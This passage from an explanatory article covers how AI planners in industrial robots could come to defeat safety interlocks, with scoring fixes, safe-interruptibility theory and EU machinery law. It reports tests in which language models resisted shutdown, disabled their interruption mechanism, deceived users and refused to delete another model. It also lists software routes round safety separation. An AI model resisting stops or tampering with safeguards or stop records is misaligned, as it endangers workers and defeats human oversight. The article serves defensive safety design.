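The last column may be the most important, because firms buy such robots partly so that one person can look after several. At 90%, that person spends a quarter of the shift opening and closing doors. Saving time was the reason people most often gave Suva's inspectors for defeating interlocks. Nobody has shown that defeat rises in proportion to the time lost, but a person who loses two hours a shift has a much stronger reason to get a spare tongue than one who loses twelve minutes.

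The success rate alone can be a poor guide to how often people must enter the robot's cell and for how long. At 200 picks a shift, a 95% success rate means ten failures, but if the robot clears four out of five by trying again, only two require entry. At five minutes each, those entries take 10 minutes. If an update raises the success rate to 97% but the six remaining failures are all jams that take five minutes each to clear, the lost time rises to 30 minutes. A buyer should therefore ask suppliers for the number and length of entries per shift, measured on parts like the buyer's own.

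The result in DGUV's table is "present" at both 95% and 90%, so the table doesn't show any of this. After an update, the firm should therefore compare the minutes lost, using a limit set in advance. For this cell, the firm might decide that more than 15 lost minutes a shift calls for a redesign, such as a chute for dropped parts, or a return to the old model.

The failure rate can also change without a model update. Shiny packaging from a new supplier or a different lamp over the bin might interfere with the robot's camera. It is safer to monitor the number of entries into the cell continuously than to wait for the next model update to check it.

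The cell's door switch signals every opening and the robot's log records every failed pick, so the firm can compare the two with almost no extra work. After the update, it should see about 20 openings a shift to match the 20 failures. If it sees four, somebody may have found a way to clear parts from outside, or the robot may be recovering by itself. Otherwise, somebody has probably defeated the interlock. Ordinary machines seldom allow this comparison because they don't record each time a person needed to go in.

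### Do the EU rules require a new assessment?

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) has several provisions on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", but none expressly requires anyone to reassess the incentive to defeat an interlock after a model update. The closest provision requires the risk assessment to include hazards that may arise during the machine's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour, if the manufacturer can foresee them when it sells the machine. The preamble adds that the assessment should address software updates foreseen at that time.

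The manufacturer therefore has to meet this duty before the sale. If it plans to send out a new AI model every three months, it should consider what happens to the people at the door if one of those models performs worse. It could score the tasks at the lowest success rate it is willing to ship, say 90%, and record that figure. The assessment would then not cover an update that fell below that rate, and the manufacturer would have to reassess.

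It is also unclear which robots these provisions cover, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out. The term could cover only models that keep learning after the sale, or also models that are fixed after training. The preamble refers to machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", which seems to fit the narrower meaning better, but it does not define the term. Under the narrower reading, a robot with a fixed model that the supplier replaces every three months might not count as self-evolving. The manufacturer should assess these updates either way, because the preamble's sentence on foreseen software updates applies to any machine.

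An update that the manufacturer did not foresee could count as a "substantial modification", since the definition includes changes by digital means. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment. The fall from 95% to 90% arguably increases a risk, because people enter the cell twice as often. However, the definition also requires that the change call for new protective measures. This one doesn't, because the existing door still protects people if nobody defeats it, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification.

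Compulsory assessment by an outside body won't fill the gap either. It covers self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. This could include a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the robot, but it does not include a planner that only decides which bottle to pick up, even though the planner's mistakes determine how often someone opens the door.

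In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which have to apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect parts of the EU's AI Act, including the article on monitoring products after sale. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the regulation yet, and that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new requirements could oblige manufacturers to monitor how a learned safety function performs in use. They are less likely to cover a planner that has no such function, because they concern AI that is a safety component or is itself a product under the regulation.

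Other provisions would help an inspector find out what happened. Control systems must allow a log of safety software versions that covers each version for five years after upload. The planner's model may not count as safety software, but the rule on evidence of software interventions should cover it. An inspector who finds a spare tongue in the switch could compare the date of the last model update with the door's record. If openings fell sharply in the same week that failures rose, the update probably gave people the reason to defeat the interlock.

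The employer, then, is mostly responsible for reassessing a robot already in use, and has to keep the safeguards working, but may not know that the model has changed. The purchase contract should require the supplier to give notice before each update, report the number of entries per shift in its own tests, and provide a way to go back to the previous model.

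## When the robot's own planner gains from defeat

A safety stop reduces a robot's output and takes up its operator's time. Developers usually judge a planner by a score, such as the number of parts moved. Many also train it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions raise the score. If the score falls whenever someone opens the guard door and stops the robot, training will tend to favour any available action that prevents those stops, including defeating the interlock. A designer could treat that gain in score much as ISO 14119 treats an operator's reasons for using a spare tongue, though the comparison is imperfect.

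### The definition of defeat, part by part

ISO's definition of defeat doesn't specify who or what performs the action. It covers an action "either manually or by using readily available objects". "Manually" suggests a human hand, but the rest fits a planner fairly well.

| Element | Operator of the milling machine | Planner of a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | the operator | the planner, through the robot's arm or through software |
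| Means | spare tongue, tape, hexagon key | the robot's gripper and tools, and any settings or accounts the planner can use |
| Result | the spindle turns with the door open | the robot keeps moving with a person inside the fence |
| Benefit | a better view, less waiting | a higher score |
| Grounds for foreseeing it | surveys and accident reports | the scoring rule, and tests of AI agents |

ISO 14119 counts tools needed for the machine's normal use, such as the operator's hexagon key, among the means of defeat. For a panel-drilling robot that tool is a drill, and for a planner that loads its own programs the nearest equivalent is an account on the robot's controller. An integrator can list the robot's tools and permissions more reliably than the contents of a workshop drawer, because someone had to fit each tool and grant each permission. But changing a setting over a network involves neither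 a hand nor an object, so on a strict reading ISO 14119 may not count it as defeat.

European law requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, so a manufacturer can't ignore the robot's planner, even though the law's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" doesn't cover it.

The designer considers benefits at the second step, when looking for an incentive, although they aren't part of the definition. A planner scored on output gains only from what raises output, so very few of the eleven benefits in the German table apply to it. Reduced travel matters if it saves time, but a lighter door doesn't matter.

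Some harmful actions fall outside the definition of defeat. If a robot leaves a full pallet in front of the guard door, nobody can open the door, so it no longer triggers stops, although the interlock still works. A technician who urgently needs to get in is no better off than if the robot had bypassed the switch.

### Scoring stops so that defeat earns nothing

In this invented example, a robot moves 60 parts an hour for an eight-hour shift, and its planner is scored on the number of parts moved. People open the guard door several times, stopping the robot for a total of 20 minutes, so it moves 460 parts instead of 480. The missing 20 parts are the planner's incentive to defeat the interlock or prevent the stops in any other way.

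The developer can change the score in two steps. The first is to divide the parts moved by the hours the robot was free to run, so that stops don't affect the score. The second is to give no credit for parts moved while a safeguard is out of action.

| Scoring rule | Interlock works all shift | Interlock defeated all shift | Gain from defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts moved | 460 | 480 | 20 parts |
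| Parts per hour free to run | 60 | 60 | none |
| The same, but nothing for output without the safeguard | 60 | 0 | a loss of the whole score |

Switching the scoring off during a stop isn't enough. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on interrupting learning robots, points out that if this amounts to ending the trial, it still limits the total reward. Here the planner would collect no points for 20 minutes, so it would finish with 460 instead of 480.

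With neutral stops alone, the planner scores the same whether or not it defeats the interlock, so any small side benefit could favour defeat. The rule about output without the safeguard makes defeat score lower, but only if somebody detects it. If the developer instead kept the simple count of parts and relied on detection, and checks caught a defeated interlock in one shift out of 30, defeat would produce an average count of 464 parts, against 460 for leaving the interlock alone. To remove the gain, checks would have to catch more than 4.2% of defeats, or more than 25% if people stopped the robot for two hours a shift. With neutral stops, any chance of detection makes defeat the worse choice on average.

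The average is misleading if the planner can tell which shifts have checks. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two learning programs in a small simulated world where a shortcut brought a penalty only when a supervisor was present. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The interlock check therefore has to run all the time, or at least give no sign of when it is running.

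Deducting points for every stop gives the planner a useful incentive to route a mobile robot away from the busy aisle, and scoring stops neutrally removes that incentive. The developer could instead deduct points for coming close to people, but if the robot's own safety scanner measures the distance, the planner can score higher when the scanner is blinded. A separate camera that the planner can't influence would avoid this, and it may be simplest for the integrator to set a fixed route.

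### From the warehouse robot of 2016 to later proposals

Researchers have worked on neutral stops for about a decade. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is therefore worth at most 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. It has not defeated a safeguard, but because of the stops it has learned to avoid the more important job. A robot in a fenced cell might similarly learn to neglect the parts nearest the door.

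Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the robot for an interruption. In the example above, a credit of one part for each stopped minute would bring the score back to 480. However, the right amount is hard to set. If the robot is on a slow job at 40 parts an hour, it loses about 13 parts in a 20-minute stop but is credited with 20, so the planner now gains from being stopped. It could then gain by provoking people into opening the door, which is no improvement, so researchers in this field want robots that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

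The 2016 paper instead treats a stop as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour that lies outside its task. The robot should go on learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimate of what an action is worth. Two standard methods differ in one term:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the **best** next action
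- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the same sum with the next action the robot **actually takes**, even if the override forced it

Suppose the best next action near the door is worth 10 points, a forced stop is worth 0, and people stop the robot half the time. If we ignore the immediate reward and the discount, Q-learning still values the position at 10, while Sarsa learns to value it at about 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: it learns from the action the robot would have chosen without the override.

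The proof requires the chance of an interruption to stay below one and approach it gradually, because interrupting the robot every time in a given situation may prevent it from ever learning the best behaviour there. *Enter the Matrix* likewise notes that the method works only if this schedule is slow enough. A door interlock can't follow such a schedule, because it must stop the robot at every opening from the first day. A developer could follow it in simulation, where a missed stop hurts nobody, and then move the trained planner to the real cell, but the proof would not cover any learning that continued there.

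Leike and colleagues tested the theory in another simulated world, where a robot could press a button to disable its own interruption mechanism. A program called A2C learned to press it. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, which is built on Q-learning, did not, although the researchers first had to adjust it to learn from the forced action. A2C uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. Most reinforcement learning of today's large language models also uses policy gradients, so the favourable result for Q-learning gives little reassurance about a planner built on a large language model.

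Later proposals change the agent's objective. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including objectives with a time limit and agents that have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. These deal mainly with permanent shutdown. A safety stop is a pause within the shift, and the 20 lost parts still count under any time limit that covers the shift, so such proposals may leave the incentive in the example unchanged.

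Stops at known times need separate treatment. If a cleaner enters the cell at ten every morning, the planner should finish the current part and put it down before then. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that such scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution, because a robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare.

### Which measures against defeat carry over

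The additional measures in ISO 14119 are aimed at a person with ordinary tools and little time. Some also work against a robot's arm, but most do nothing against a planner that acts through software.

| Measure | Against the robot's arm | Against changes through software |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting out of reach | good for a fixed arm, whose reach is known; doubtful for a mobile robot | none |
| Shielding or hidden mounting | about as good as against a hand | none |
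| High coding | good, unless a matching actuator is within reach | none |
| Non-detachable fixing | depends on the tool the robot carries | none |
| Monitoring, or a second switch | good | good only if the planner can't alter the signals or the check |
| Delayed restart after a forced lock | depends on how the score treats the delay | depends on who controls the delay |

A robot whose job is drilling can drill out a rivet that would stop an operator with a hexagon key. Designers work out the holding force of a magnetic lock from how hard a person can pull, and a large industrial arm can pull harder. An operator with a part to finish will soon give up on a switch that is hard to defeat, while a robot may run all night with nobody watching.

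The delayed restart conflicts with neutral scoring. The 10-minute wait after somebody forces a magnetic lock is a deterrent because it reduces output, and at 60 parts an hour the planner would lose 10 parts. If the developer treats all stopped time as neutral, the wait doesn't lower the planner's score and no longer deters it. The score should therefore be neutral only for stops that began with a proper opening of the door.

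Against software, the measure that matters is one the table of mechanical measures doesn't contain. The safety functions must run on a control system that the planner cannot write to. ISO 14119 leaves this to other standards. The planner may need to read whether the door is open, so that it can plan around a stop, but nothing it sends should be able to change:

- the signals from the door switches and scanners
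- the safety program and its settings, such as speed limits and stopping distances
- the record of openings, stops and faults
- the figures for stopped time that go into the planner's score

The last item is the easiest to forget, because the score is usually part of the developer's software, not the machine's safety documents. If the planner can edit the record of stops, it can raise its score without tampering with the interlock. The firm also can no longer compare door openings with failed picks, which could reveal that a person has defeated the interlock.

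A buyer can check the separation without understanding the model. The supplier logs in with the planner's account and tries to change a speed limit in the safety settings, which should fail. The buyer should also ask about indirect routes, such as an engineering laptop that the planner can reach and that can load new safety programs. A password that the planner can read also defeats the separation, just as an accessible spare tongue defeats a coded interlock.

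Even with write protection, a planner that sends messages to staff could report that a working door switch is faulty, and a technician might then bridge it. A firm can reduce this risk by requiring staff to test the switch before they act on such a message.

### What tests of AI agents have found

Most published tests concern software agents that receive an instruction to stop, and few involve robots.

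- Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, reports that a language model in control of a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown, in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.
- Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.
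- Biyani and colleagues found that seven models failed to comply with genuine stop requests in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three sets of programming and computer tasks.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reported on a study in which models defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

The figures differ so widely partly because the tests were different. The 97% rate is the extreme for particular models under particular wording, while the averages in *ShutdownMod* cover seven models and six kinds of request. Results also varied widely among those seven models. One failed to comply in 11.7% of cases in one setting, while two stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

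Even the low rates would be too high for a safety function. If a robot's stops depended on its planner complying, people stopped it 20 times a shift, and it failed to comply 1.4% of the time, it would ignore one stop every three or four shifts. No designer would accept a door switch that failed nearly that often, though the 1.4% rate comes from programming work and may not hold for robots.

An interlock avoids this problem because it cuts the movement whatever the planner would have done next. Biyani and colleagues also found a difficulty with any request to a planner. When the models couldn't check who had sent a request, they generally complied less with real requests, yet one model stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones. A separate safety control system doesn't rely on the planner to judge whether a request is real.

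The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often a planner would get past a well-separated interlock. They are better evidence that interference is foreseeable, so a manufacturer who gives a language model write access to a robot's safety settings can no longer claim that nobody could have predicted it.

### Whether software can have a motivation

ISO calls the incentive "motivation to defeat", which fits an operator who is tired of walking round to the door. Applied to software, the term may lead a designer to look for a will that doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports this objection. It examines a Palisade Research test in which models had resisted shutdown, and analyses the reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it perceived as its main goal. When the researchers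 stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. On this account, the fault was an unclear instruction, and talk of motives would have distracted from fixing it.

A designer only needs the planner's behaviour to be predictable. ISO's definition of defeat doesn't depend on the operator's motive, and a planner doesn't need a motive either. A2C, the program that learned to disable its own interruption mechanism, ran on a network with two layers of 100 nodes each. Few people would say it had wishes, but anyone who had read the scoring rule could have predicted the result. Incentive here means the difference between the score with the interlock defeated and the score with it working.

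Clearer instructions are worth writing, but they don't always stop a model from resisting shutdown. The clarified prompt also ended the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, but Google DeepMind examined only one test environment, and Schlatter et al. found that some models interfered even after an explicit instruction. In its robot dog trials, Palisade Research also found that instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulation but did not end it. Schlatter et al. add that the models were less likely to follow the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

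The reply also depends on somebody knowing what the planner is optimising, which is a harder problem. The German table works because operators have similar bodies and jobs, so its eleven benefits cover most of what they could gain, and a designer who is unsure can ask one of them. Nobody can draw up such a list for a learned system, because training on a score doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue only that score. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that the models received in the task, and they warn that models with misaligned goals from training may resist more. The refusals to delete another model are a possible example. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that safety training against causing harm may have spread to the "harm" of deleting an AI partner, and an assessor is unlikely to have listed avoiding that as a benefit.

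Asking the system for its reasons is a poor substitute for asking an operator. Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave for not stopping, and unfinished work was a common one. But in one of the three sets of tasks, 52.1% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and the researchers say their labels do not establish the underlying motivation.

The theoretical literature that Biyani and colleagues summarise gives a partial answer. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, because a system that has stopped can't pursue one. A designer may therefore not need the full list to expect an incentive. This argument gives a reason to enter "present" for a planner whose goals nobody knows, but it can never justify "low". The scoring rules above are still worth adopting, since they remove the one gain that the developer certainly created. For the milling machine's operator, a successful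 redesign could end the procedure at the third step, but for a learned planner the designer has to go on to the fourth and separate the safety control system, whatever the score rewards.
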